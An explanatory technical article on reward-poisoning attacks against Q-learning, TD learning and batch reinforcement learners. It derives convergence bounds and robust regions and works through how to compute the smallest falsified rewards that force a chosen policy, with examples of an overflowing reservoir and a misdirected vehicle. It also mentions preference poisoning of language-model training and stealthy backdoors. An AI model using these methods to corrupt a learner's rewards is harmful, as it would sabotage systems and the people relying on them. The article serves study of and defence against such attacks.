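# Reward corruption attacks on Q-learning and meta-learning agents: where the learner ends up, which attacks are optimal, and how far the guarantees reach

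## How Q-learning uses rewards and where an attacker can alter them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward is the program's only evidence of which actions were right, so a person who can change the reward can change what the program learns without touching the program or its environment. This is reward corruption, also called reward poisoning. Much of the theory concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 and that is simple enough to prove results about. Other work covers learners built on neural networks, and meta-learning, in which a program trains on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one.

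### The decision problem and its values

The usual model of the learner's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world then moves to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The learner's task is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards with the reward t steps from now multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

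The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. Several policies may tie for best, but Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, note that the Q* values are unique, and a learner that has them needs nothing else: in each state it takes the action with the highest entry. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation,

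Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of behaving as well as possible from wherever it leads.

An example with one state and two actions is enough to follow most of the attacks on this scheme. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.8, both lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. The best plan is to choose A forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so Q*(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Q*(B) is the value of choosing B once and A ever after, which is 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The action gap, the difference between these values, is 0.2. Choosing B every time is worth only 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B has to overcome the gap of 0.2, and the learner loses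 2 if the attack succeeds permanently.

### Why the estimates settle

The Bellman equation has Q* on both sides, so it defines Q* in terms of itself. The right-hand side, treated as an operation, turns any table of guesses into a new table. This operation is called the Bellman operator, and Q* is the table it leaves unchanged.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, show why exactly one such table exists. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, applying the operator to both and subtracting the results cancels the reward r(s, a), which is the same in both. This leaves γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between the two tables' maxima. Two maxima over the same actions cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the entries, so each difference is at most d, and so is their average. The new tables therefore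 differ by at most γd. Since γ is less than 1, the operator always brings tables closer together, by at least that factor, which makes it a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a space like this has exactly one fixed point.

In the two-action world, if the values of A and B start at zero, applying the operator repeatedly gives (1, 0.8), then (1.9, 1.7), then (2.71, 2.51), and the largest error falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29. The reward drops out at the first step of the proof, so the contraction holds for any bounded reward function, true or corrupted. The rewards only determine where the fixed point lies.

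A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot apply the Bellman operator. Q-learning works from single experiences instead. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the learner changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the bracket, which is a one-sample approximation of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The reward enters only through this bracket, but it can also affect other entries, because the changed entry may later supply the maximum in their updates.

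Early estimates can rank actions wrongly even without an attack. If the two-action table starts at zero and α = 0.5, trying A gives Q(A) = 0.5. Trying B next gives Q(B) = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.625, so B has the higher estimate even though it is the worse action. Trying A again raises Q(A) to about 1.03, which restores the correct order.

Watkins and Dayan proved that such errors die out and the table converges to Q* with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, the table has a separate entry for every state-action pair, and the step sizes meet two conditions. Over all visits to each pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. The first condition lets the estimates move as far as they need to from a bad starting guess, and the second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. A step size of 1/(n + 1) at the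 nth visit meets both conditions, while a constant step of 0.1 fails the second and 1/(n + 1)² fails the first.

These requirements also imply that the learner must visit every state-action pair infinitely often. No single step exceeds 1, so, as Regehr and Ayoub remark, the sum cannot be infinite otherwise. Watkins and Dayan concede that this condition may look strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker ones. In practice, a learner usually meets it by taking a random action with some small fixed probability and the best-looking action otherwise. The learner therefore never entirely stops trying the actions that an attacker wants it to avoid.

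Practitioners rarely keep a separate visit counter for each state-action pair. They usually shrink the step size with the total number of steps, so a proof must show that each pair still gets enough of those steps. Zhang (2025) proved this in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. The step size at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, a range that comes from the proof technique and not from a known limit of the algorithm. The result also assumes that the learner follows one fixed policy, under which the sequence of state-action pairs can get from any pair to any other and is not periodic. The machine-checked result does not cover a learner that acts on its own changing estimates, but the older theorem does if the learner visits each pair often enough.

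All of this concerns the limit of infinite experience. For finite experience, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) cites a known result that, with high probability, the error after T steps is on the order of 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

### The attacker's position

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard setup, in which the attacker sits between the environment and the learner. In each round the learner picks an action, and the environment moves to its next state and produces a reward r. The attacker adds a number δ to r, and the learner performs its ordinary update using r + δ. The attacker does not alter the states the learner observes or the learner's code.

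Other attacks distort the policy's observations after training has ended, for instance by altering a few pixels in a video game. These attacks can do a lot of harm, but unlike reward corruption, they don't change the policy itself.

An attacker can falsify rewards in several ways. A recommendation system may take clicks, purchases or viewing time as its reward, and fake users can generate all three. A conversational program may learn from the sentiment of the replies it gets, which a hostile user can fake. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release, though this real incident was hardly a controlled test of an attack on Q-learning. Attackers can also tamper with sensors. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) describes a drone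 whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, so anyone who spoofs its GPS signal also falsifies its reward. Human labels can be altered too, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who flips as few as possible of the human preference judgements that developers use to train language models.

### Knowledge, limits and goals

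An attacker may know the environment, the learning algorithm, the learner's current estimates, or some mixture of these, and theorems that look alike often differ here. Huang and Zhu sort attackers into four grades. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities, the true reward of every state-action pair and the history so far. A peer attacker sees only what the learner would see without the attack, namely states, actions and true rewards as they occur. An ignorant attacker sees past reward signals alone, and a blind attacker sees nothing. (Huang and Zhu write in terms of costs that the learner minimises; this only flips the sign.)

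Their grades do not cover the learner's own Q-table. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment and the algorithm and sees the current Q-values at every step, but not future randomness. Seeing the Q-values directly helps the attacker less than it seems, because an attacker who knows the algorithm, its step sizes and its starting table can compute the current values by running the same updates on the same data.

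The assumption that the attacker knows the environment is more doubtful. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) objects that earlier attacks needed the parameters of the decision process, which an attacker could perhaps obtain for a small tabular problem but hardly for a large modern system. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts with no knowledge of the environment or the algorithm, and assumes only a no-regret learner, one whose average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero as it gains experience.

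The attacker's knowledge also determines which kinds of attack are possible. In a fixed attack, the change to the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. In an adaptive attack, it also depends on the learner's current estimates. Huang and Zhu focus on fixed attacks that always give the same false reward for the same state-action pair. They call these attacks stealthy, reasoning that such consistency is hard to detect.

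Attack models also limit what the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every reward, but by no more than Δ at each step. Huang and Zhu subtract an attack cost from the attacker's objective. This cost can be the sum of the sizes of all the changes or the number of falsified signals, and it can be set to infinity in states the attacker cannot access.

Maity and Mitra use a corrupted fraction ε, below one half. At each step, the learner receives an honest reward with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it receives a value of any size chosen by the attacker. Suppose that in the two-action world the attacker can replace one in every hundred rewards for A. Replacing it with −20 lowers A's average reward from 1 to 0.79, just below B's average of 0.8. Under the per-step bound, an attacker with Δ = 0.05 can change every reward but cannot reverse the order of the averages,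 because lowering A and raising B by that much leaves A at 0.95 and B at 0.85.

Most work on poisoning in reinforcement learning studies targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. The policy can be partial. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker name a set of acceptable actions for each state, which in many states may include every action. An untargeted attacker just wants the learner to do badly. With only two actions, the two goals coincide, because B is both the target and the worse action. With a third action that gave zero reward, the goals would differ, because the untargeted attacker would prefer that the learner choose it.

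### What "optimal" can mean for an attack

An attack can be optimal in the sense that it changes the rewards as little as possible. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) studies a learner that trains on stored data, and in its experiments the attacker forces a target policy on the learner with small changes to the rewards. Which attack is smallest depends on how the change is measured. To make B come out ahead in the example, the attacker can lower A's reward by slightly more than 0.2, or lower A's by 0.1 and raise B's by slightly more than 0.1. The total change is about the same. The first attack is smaller by the number of altered entries, and the second is smaller by the sum of squared changes or the largest single change.

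Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the expected number of steps, over an endless run, at which the learner's table disagrees with the target policy. They call an attack feasible if that number is finite. If a learner adopts B and later drifts back to A, the steps it spends back at A also count. The size of the changes doesn't matter as long as each stays within Δ, so an attack that is optimal in this sense may be wasteful by the previous measure.

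For attacks that run indefinitely, a third standard is how slowly the total corruption grows. Suppose the attacker falsifies only A's reward, and so must alter a reward whenever the learner tries A. If the learner acts at random with probability 0.1 and half of those random choices fall on A, it tries A in at least 5% of steps forever, and the total corruption grows in proportion to time. If B appears better under the falsified rewards, a no-regret learner tries A in a vanishing share of steps, and the total can grow more slowly. Claims of optimality here usually concern the rate of growth and ignore constant factors, so an attack can have the best possible rate and still require a hundred times as much corruption as another with the same rate.

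The weakest sense of "optimal" is locally optimal. When attacker and learner both adjust many parameters in small steps, as in some work on meta-learning, a proof may establish only an approximate stationary point, where no small step improves either side's objective by more than a set tolerance. A much better attack may exist further away.

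## What Q-learning converges to when rewards are falsified consistently

If the attacker picks a false reward for every state and action before learning starts and always delivers it, the learner is running ordinary Q-learning on a decision problem with the original states, actions and transition probabilities but different rewards. Huang and Zhu worked out what the estimates then converge to and which false rewards lead the learner to a policy the attacker chose. Huang and Zhu use costs, but the formulas below use rewards, except in their reservoir study, which is easier to follow in costs.

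### Does consistency hide an attack?

Huang and Zhu call these attacks stealthy, and the name has some basis, though they don't test the attacks against any detector. In their model the true rewards are deterministic, so a learner that got 1 for action A and later got 0.7 for it would have proof of tampering. A consistent attacker leaves no such contradiction. The false rewards also define a valid decision problem, so more experience of the same kind won't expose them. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also assumes that the learner sees only the poisoned reward function.

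Consistency hides the attack only from someone who has no other information about the rewards. An operator who knows roughly what the rewards should be, or who kept records from before the attack, can compare them with what the agent receives. If the true rewards are noisy, rewards that repeat exactly are also suspicious, although an attacker could avoid this by adding a fixed amount to each noisy reward. Other papers use "stealth" more strictly. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how far the poisoned data deviate from clean data and how well detectors identify them. *SleeperNets* (2024) requires a stealthy attack to leave the agent behaving normally on its original task, and proves that fixed false rewards cannot always achieve this.

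Huang and Zhu's four grades of attacker differ in how they can vary the false signal. Omniscient and peer attackers can make it depend on the state, the action and the true reward. An ignorant attacker sees only the reward signal, so it can only apply a function to that signal. This can still mislead the learner. If the attacker flips the sign of every reward in the two-action world, A gives a reward of −1 and B gives −0.8, so the learner settles on B. A blind attacker can only overwrite the signal with unrelated values. The exact calculations below require the transition probabilities and all the true rewards, which only the omniscient attacker has from the start.

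### Why the estimates still settle

Huang and Zhu prove that Q-learning under a bounded, consistent attack converges with probability 1 to the Q-function of the falsified problem. They split each update into an average movement and a random error. The average movement takes the Q-table towards the table that the Bellman operator would produce from the false rewards. The error arises because the learner sees one sampled next state instead of the average over all of them, and the error's expected value is zero whatever happened before. The false reward adds nothing to the error, since it is the same every time. The operator is still a contraction with a unique fixed point, as it is for any bounded rewards. Under the usual conditions on step sizes, standard results on noisy iterations of this kind then imply that Q-learning converges to that fixed point.

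Their version of the algorithm updates every entry of the Q-table at each step. Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers the learner that updates one entry at a time, because the theorem requires rewards to be bounded but doesn't require them to be true.

Q-learning can converge even if the false rewards are not strictly consistent. As Maity and Mitra note, classical results also allow noisy rewards if extreme values are rare enough. An attacker who inserts arbitrarily large values can break this condition. But if the attacker draws each false reward afresh from a fixed distribution that meets it, the learner converges to the Q-function for the average rewards. If the attacker keeps changing those averages, the Q-table may never converge, and the analysis needs different tools, such as the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues derive for attacks that may vary over time. Huang and Zhu point out that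 an attacker with a target policy has no reason to prevent convergence, because it wants the Q-table to converge to the wrong values.

In the two-action world, A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0.8, and γ = 0.9. Suppose the attacker raises B's reward to 1.05. Under the falsified reward, choosing B forever is worth 1.05 / 0.1 = 10.5, while choosing A once and then returning to B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 10.45, so the learner settles on B. The attack raises its estimated return from 10 to 10.5 but lowers its true return from 10 to 8.

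### How far the limit can move

Write r̃ for the false rewards, Q̃ for the table the learner converges to under them, and Δ for the largest change to any single reward. Q̃ and Q* each satisfy a Bellman equation, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q̃(s, a) − Q*(s, a) = r̃(s, a) − r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [max Q̃(s′, a′) − max Q*(s′, a′)].

Let d be the largest difference between the two tables in any entry. The change in reward is at most Δ. The average of the bracket over next states is at most d, for the same reason as in the contraction proof. That makes every entry on the left at most Δ + γd in size, including the largest, so d ≤ Δ + γd. Rearranging gives

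d ≤ Δ / (1 − γ).

This is a Lipschitz bound, which means the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The multiple here is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Raising B's reward by 0.25 could therefore have moved the estimates by up to 2.5, but it moved B's by 0.7 and A's by 0.45. The argument doesn't require an attacker, and *Tracking Drift* (2026) uses it for environments whose rewards and transitions change over time.

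*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) restates the bound under the name "No Butterfly Effect". The name fits the values better than the policy, because when two actions nearly tie, a tiny change in reward can change which action the learner picks even though it barely changes the values.

### False rewards that cannot produce the target policy

To adopt the target policy, the learner needs a limit in which the target action has the highest value in every state. Consider a state where another action is better in Q*. The smallest adjustment that closes the gap, measured by the largest change to any entry, raises the target action by half the gap and lowers the best action by the other half. So Q̃ must differ from Q* by at least half the largest gap between a target action and the best action in its state. Since Q̃ can differ from Q* by at most Δ/(1 − γ), the attack fails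 whenever

Δ < (1 − γ) × (largest gap) / 2.

Huang and Zhu call the set of false rewards that satisfy this condition the robust region. In the two-action world the gap is 0.2, and half of that multiplied by 1 − γ is 0.01, so an attacker who changes each reward by less than 0.01 cannot make the learner settle on B.

They also observe that for any two policies there are Q-tables arbitrarily close together that lead to them. Those tables all lie close to a tie for the best action, so the result doesn't mean that the slightest attack on any learner could produce any policy. A particular learner is protected by the distance from its own Q* to the nearest tie, which is positive whenever the optimal policy is unique.

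The true threshold here is ten times the guaranteed one. Changes of 0.02 or 0.09 also fail, because B's reward has to overtake A's, and that takes a change of more than 0.1 to each. The guarantee is this conservative because the Lipschitz bound allows for the largest possible shift in values. In this world, that shift comes from adding the same amount to both rewards, which doesn't change their order.

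In other problems the guarantee is exact. Suppose the learner chooses once, with no way back, between A, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and B, which gives 0.8. The values are 10 and 8, so the gap is 2 and the robust region extends to 0.1. An attacker who lowers every reward on A's side and raises every reward on B's side by slightly more than 0.1 reverses the choice. No formula that uses only the gap and γ can therefore guarantee a larger robust region.

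A lower bound on Δ based on the harm done by the target policy can be tighter. Changing every reward by at most Δ changes the value of any fixed policy by at most Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can therefore raise the target policy's apparent value by at most that much and lower the optimal policy's by the same amount. So if the target policy loses L from some state under the true rewards, the attacker needs Δ ≥ (1 − γ)L / 2 to make it look at least as good as the optimal one. In the original two-action world, choosing B forever loses 2, so the bound is 0.1, which is the true threshold. This bound is never lower than the one from the robust region, because the gap counts the loss from one wrong action followed by optimal actions, while L counts the loss from following the target policy throughout. The bound also implies that an attacker must change at least some rewards by a large amount to make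 a very harmful policy look optimal.

Huang and Zhu suggest that a learner that knew the target policy could use the robust region to assess its own safety. But the region's radius depends on the true Q*, and a learner under attack has only Q̃. Because the Lipschitz bound works in both directions, the learner can still check an action using Q̃ if it knows that no reward has changed by more than Δ. If the action's value in Q̃ exceeds all the others by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), it is also the best action under Q*.

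An attack can leave the robust region and still fail, since the false rewards may point in the wrong direction. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attack to succeed in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Huang and Zhu give a separate exact condition for the table-based case.

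### How to choose false rewards that work

The Q-values that the learner converges to are a piecewise linear function of the false rewards. Suppose the attacker in the two-action world raises B's reward by x. While x is below 0.2, A still has the higher Q-value, so Q̃(A) stays at 10 and Q̃(B) = 9.8 + x. Above 0.2, the learned policy chooses B at every future step, and each of those steps includes the increase, so Q̃(B) = 8 + 10x and Q̃(A) = 8.2 + 9x. When the policy changes at x = 0.2, the slope of Q̃(B) jumps from 1 to 10 and the slope of Q̃(A) from 0 to 9.

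Huang and Zhu show that this holds in general. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, the limit for an action shifts by the change to that action's own reward plus the expected discounted sum of later reward changes under that policy. An attacker who knows the transition probabilities can therefore predict the new table exactly, up to the point where the optimal policy changes.

Conversely, every Q-table is the limit for exactly one set of false rewards, which the attacker can find by solving the Bellman equation for r̃. If the attacker wants the learner to end up with 5 for A and 6 for B, the false rewards must be 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4 for A and 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6 for B. An attacker who can falsify every reward by any amount can therefore make the learner adopt any policy.

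An attacker with less freedom needs to know which false rewards install the target policy and which don't. Let V†(s) be the value of following the target policy from state s under the false rewards. The learner adopts the target policy as its unique choice if and only if

r̃(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V†(s′) < V†(s)

for every state s and every action a other than the target action. In words, a single departure from the target policy must always look like a mistake. V† depends only on the false rewards of the target actions, and it is linear in them, so these are all linear inequalities. An attacker can fix the rewards of the target actions, compute V†, and then read off how low the other rewards must be. The inequalities also allow standard software to search for the attack with the smallest sum of squared changes.

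An attacker who can falsify rewards only in certain accessible states can still influence behaviour in the other, honest states, because actions there may lead to accessible ones. Huang and Zhu give a sufficient condition for this to work whatever the true rewards are. The attacker must be able to change the target actions' rewards in the accessible states so that every unwanted action in every honest state becomes worse relative to the target action. It can then scale up this change until it outweighs the true rewards, and finally lower the rewards for unwanted actions in the accessible states until the learner avoids those too. The condition depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy, and the attacker can check it with linear programming. It fails, for instance, if no action in some honest state ever leads to an accessible one. Even then, the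 attack may still work for particular true rewards.

### The water reservoir

Huang and Zhu illustrate this with a simulated hydroelectric reservoir. It has three water levels, and the learner opens or closes the valve that feeds the turbine. The discount factor is 0.8. Negative costs represent income from electricity, and the cost of 30 for a closed valve at the highest level reflects the danger of overflow. The learner prefers the action with the lower Q* value.

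| Water level | Cost, valve closed | Cost, valve open | Q*, valve closed | Q*, valve open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 30 | −5 | 8.71 | −26.61 |
| Medium | 6 | −10 | −15.48 | −27.19 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | −19.12 | −15.30 |

The optimal policy opens the valve at the two upper levels and closes it at the lowest so that the reservoir can refill. The attacker wants the learner to keep the valve closed at the highest level too, which would make the reservoir overflow. The gap at that level is 35.32. Multiplying half of it, 17.66, by 1 − 0.8 gives a robust region of 3.532, so an attacker who can change costs by at most 3.5 is certain to fail.

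In fact the attacker needs far more than that. A full reservoir with a closed valve stays full in this model, so the target policy costs 30 at every step, or 150 in total. The optimal policy costs −26.61, so the loss is 176.61, and the harm-based formula gives a minimum change of 17.66. The exact inequalities give the same threshold, which is five times the guaranteed one. An attacker who could falsify only the cost of the closed valve at the highest level would have to lower that cost by the whole gap, from 30 to below about −5.3.

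To check the Lipschitz bound, Huang and Zhu generated 100 random falsifications, and all of them stayed within it, as the theorem requires. The random changes were never negative, so this check didn't include attacks that raise some costs and lower others, which are the most likely to change a policy. In another example, where the cost of the closed valve at the highest level was 9 instead of 30, they changed the costs by between −0.2 and 2. The bound allows a shift of up to 10, and the largest actual shift was 5.68. The linear formula predicted the new table correctly, and the policy did not change.

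The study also shows that an attacker can change the learner's behaviour at one water level by falsifying costs at another. If the attacker makes the open valve at the medium level appear to cost 1.5 instead of earning 10, the learner has no reason to refill the reservoir and leaves the valve open at the lowest level.

For a full attack, Huang and Zhu choose a target policy that closes the valve at the highest level and opens it at the other two. They set the false costs of these actions to 3, 2 and 1, which gives the target policy values of 15, 7.14 and 5. They then set the cost of each unwanted action 1 above the minimum that the inequalities require. (For the open valve at the highest level they print 10.86 where their formula gives 8.4, but either number installs the policy.)

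The attacker can get the same result by falsifying costs only when the reservoir is full. Given the true costs in the table, reporting 9 for a closed valve and 39 for an open one is enough. The learner then estimates such high costs for a full reservoir that, once it reaches the lowest level, it keeps the valve open and never lets the water rise again.

### When the learner only estimates values

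The 2020 chapter adds a result for temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), which estimates the value of a given policy without looking for a better one. After each step, the learner compares its estimate for the current state with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and corrects its estimates by a fraction of the difference. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction also goes to states it visited earlier. Huang and Zhu's learner represents values as a weighted sum of a few features of the state, so it may not be able to match the true values exactly.

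Under a bounded, consistent attack the estimates again converge. Let η be the size of the falsification and x the resulting shift in the estimates, both measured as root-mean-square averages that weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The proof gives

x ≤ [γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)] x + η / (1 − γλ),

and when one solves this for x, λ drops out and leaves x ≤ η/(1 − γ). The total error can also include a part that has nothing to do with the attack and comes from the limited features. Its bound does depend on λ. It equals the smallest error those features allow when λ = 1, and with γ = 0.9 it is about 2.3 times as large when λ = 0.

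Huang and Zhu conclude that the choice of λ does not affect robustness. This holds in the worst case if the features can represent a constant, because adding the same amount to every reward shifts every estimate by that amount divided by 1 − γ, whatever λ is. A particular falsification can still do more damage at one value of λ than at another.

The test case is a random walk over 20 states in a row, with γ = 0.9. The costs rise from 1 at the left end to 10 in the middle and fall back to 1 at the right end. The learner fits a quadratic curve to the values, using 100,000 steps of experience. When the attacker reports a cost of 20 instead of 1 in the last state, the estimates become badly wrong in many other states too, for both λ = 0 and λ = 1. The theorem's bound on the shift is about 42, which is large compared with the average true value of 55. Part of the error comes from using a quadratic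 curve, which has only three parameters, so raising one end changes its shape everywhere. In a table with a separate entry for each state, the error would fade with distance from the falsified state.

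## The cheapest change to recorded rewards that produces a chosen policy

Huang and Zhu's inequalities describe all the false rewards that make a learner adopt a target policy. An attacker will often want the ones that differ least from the true rewards. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues showed how to compute them for a learner that trains on stored data.

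The learner has a list of T records, each holding a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then finds the best policy as if those estimates were exact. Q-learning that kept replaying the same records would converge to the same Q-values, because the records would serve as its environment. The attacker knows the list and the learner's method, and can change any recorded reward by any amount before training starts, but doesn't change the states or actions. An attacker who intervenes during learning has to plan a sequence of changes, which *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking* (Zhang, 2021) treats as an optimal-control problem.

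### The attacker's optimisation problem

Write r for the recorded rewards, r̃ for the false ones, π† for the target policy, and R̂ and P̂ for the learner's estimates. The attacker chooses r̃ to

minimise ‖r̃ − r‖

subject to

R̂(s, a) = the average of r̃ over the records of action a in state s,

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)),

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

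The bars denote a p-norm, which measures the size of the change, and the attacker chooses p. With p = 1 the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and with p = ∞ it is the largest absolute change. The target action must beat every other action by a margin m. Without this margin there would be no smallest successful change, because the attacker could always make any successful change slightly smaller.

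The problem is convex, which means that any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and the size of its change to the rewards is at most the same weighted average of their sizes. The maximum in the Bellman equation would normally make the problem non-convex, but the last constraint already makes the target action the best one in every state, so Ma and colleagues replace the maximum with that action's Q-value. All the constraints are then linear in the rewards and Q-values.

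In a convex problem, a solution that no small adjustment can improve is also the best one overall. Standard software can therefore find a globally optimal attack, meaning that no smaller change to the rewards in the same records achieves the same margin. A smaller margin may allow a smaller change, and a different norm may favour a different attack. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker knows exactly which transition probabilities the learner will estimate.

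The attack is feasible whenever every state-action pair appears in the records, because any Q-table can be produced by some set of false rewards, as in Huang and Zhu's analysis. Ma and colleagues use a table with m for every target action and zero for every other action, which requires rewards of (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for the others. This attack may require large changes to the recorded rewards.

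### The two-action world

Suppose the list holds one record of A, with a reward of 1, and one of B, with a reward of 0.8, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B with a margin of 0.02. Since both actions lead back to the same state, the margin depends only on the two rewards. If the attacker lowers A's reward by x and raises B's by y, the constraint is

(0.8 + y) − (1 − x) ≥ 0.02, or x + y ≥ 0.22.

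Going beyond 0.22 only adds cost, so x + y = 0.22. The squared cost is then

x² + y² = (x + y)²/2 + (x − y)²/2 = 0.0242 + (x − y)²/2,

which is smallest when x = y = 0.11. The false rewards are 0.89 for A and 0.91 for B, and the learner computes Q-values of 9.08 and 9.10. Putting the whole change on A would double the squared cost, from 0.0242 to 0.0484.

The split changes if one action has more records than the other. With 90 records of A and 10 of B, the attacker minimises 90x² + 10y², where x is the amount taken off each reward for A and y is the amount added to each reward for B. The best attack has x = 0.022 and y = 0.198. Moving the average reward of a rarely recorded action takes less total change because fewer entries need to be altered.

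Ma and colleagues prove that at least one of the smallest attacks always shifts every record of the same state-action pair by the same amount. An attacker who minimises squared changes therefore ends up with a fixed attack, even without seeking one. Filtering out outlying rewards wouldn't help much against this attack, because all the records for a pair shift together. With p = 1, the attacker can also put the whole change for a pair on a single record without increasing the total change.

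### Bounds on the cost

The attacker can estimate the cost before solving the problem. Let D be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's Q-value falls short of the best alternative in the unaltered data, plus the margin m. (If no state has a shortfall even after adding the margin, D is zero and no attack is necessary.) Let n be the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. Ma and colleagues show that the cost of the best attack lies between

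(1 − γ) D n^(1/p) / 2 and (1 + γ) D T^(1/p) / 2.

The lower bound follows from the same reasoning as Huang and Zhu's robust region. The average reward of some state-action pair has to change by at least (1 − γ)D/2, and that pair has at least n records. For the upper bound, the attacker can raise every target action's Q-value by D/2 and lower all others by D/2, which requires changing each reward by at most (1 + γ)D/2.

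In the two-action world with one record per action, D is 0.22. For p = 2, the smallest successful attack has size about 0.156, and the bounds on that size are 0.011 and about 0.296. From bounds this far apart, the attacker learns only the order of magnitude of the change needed. The gap widens as γ approaches 1 or as some state-action pairs become much rarer in the list of records.

The upper bound grows in proportion to T for p = 1 and to √T for p = 2, and it doesn't grow for p = ∞. Collecting more data can protect the learner only if the attacker has a limited total budget. If the operator copies every record a hundred times, the attacker can make the same change to each copy without changing any single reward by more than before.

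### Attacks on small simulated worlds

The 2019 experiments use small simulated worlds. The simplest has two states, and the learner earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other state, with γ = 0.9. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with the Q-value of moving at least 1 above that of staying. The best attack swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. This changes the Q-values for staying and moving from 10 and 9 to 9 and 10. The total change to the rewards is 2 in the 2-norm. Half of that is due to the required margin, since setting all four rewards to 0.5 is a change of only 1 and already produces a tie.

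Ma and colleagues compared this with reward shaping, which alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Their shaped rewards were 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Shaping also changed each of the four rewards by 1, but in a direction that left the learner still choosing to stay.

In a grid world, the learner had to walk to a goal. Entering most cells gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave 2, and a shortcut led through two cells that gave −10 each. The learner normally took the longer route, and the attacker made it take the shortcut. When the 2-norm was used to measure the size of the change, the attacker raised rewards along the shortcut and lowered them along the usual route, with larger changes near the start.

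Under the 1-norm, the attacker had to change only one reward, adding 3.27 to the reward for moving up in the goal state, where the agent stays forever and every reward should be zero. The agent can then collect a reward at every step after reaching the goal, so it does better by crossing the low-reward cells to get there sooner. This attack is very sparse, but an operator who knew that rewards in the goal state should be zero could easily spot it. In a second grid with two goals, the attacker sent the learner to the more distant one, which gave a reward of 2 instead of 1.

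### A controller for a moving vehicle

The same approach works for a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states. The next state is a linear function of the current state and control signal, plus noise, and the loss is quadratic in the state and control signal. The learner fits the dynamics and the loss to recorded data, then computes the best control rule, which is always linear in the state. The attacker's target must therefore be a linear rule that is optimal for some quadratic loss. The attacker can ensure this by choosing such a loss and solving for its best rule.

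This attack problem is harder because the learner keeps its fitted loss within limits that ensure a well-defined minimum, and the attacker has to account for this restricted fit inside its own optimisation. Ma and colleagues instead remove the limits from the learner's fit and require the attacker to choose rewards for which the fitted loss satisfies them anyway. The new problem is convex, but it excludes some attacks that would have worked. Its solution is globally optimal among the remaining attacks, but an excluded attack may change the rewards less.

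One test used a simulated vehicle that starts at (1, 1) and, without an attack, drives to the origin. The learner had 400 records from a drive with random forces. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop near (0, 1), and the learned control rule matched the target rule in every printed digit. The rewards were typically about 5.6 in size, and the attacker typically changed them by about 0.04.

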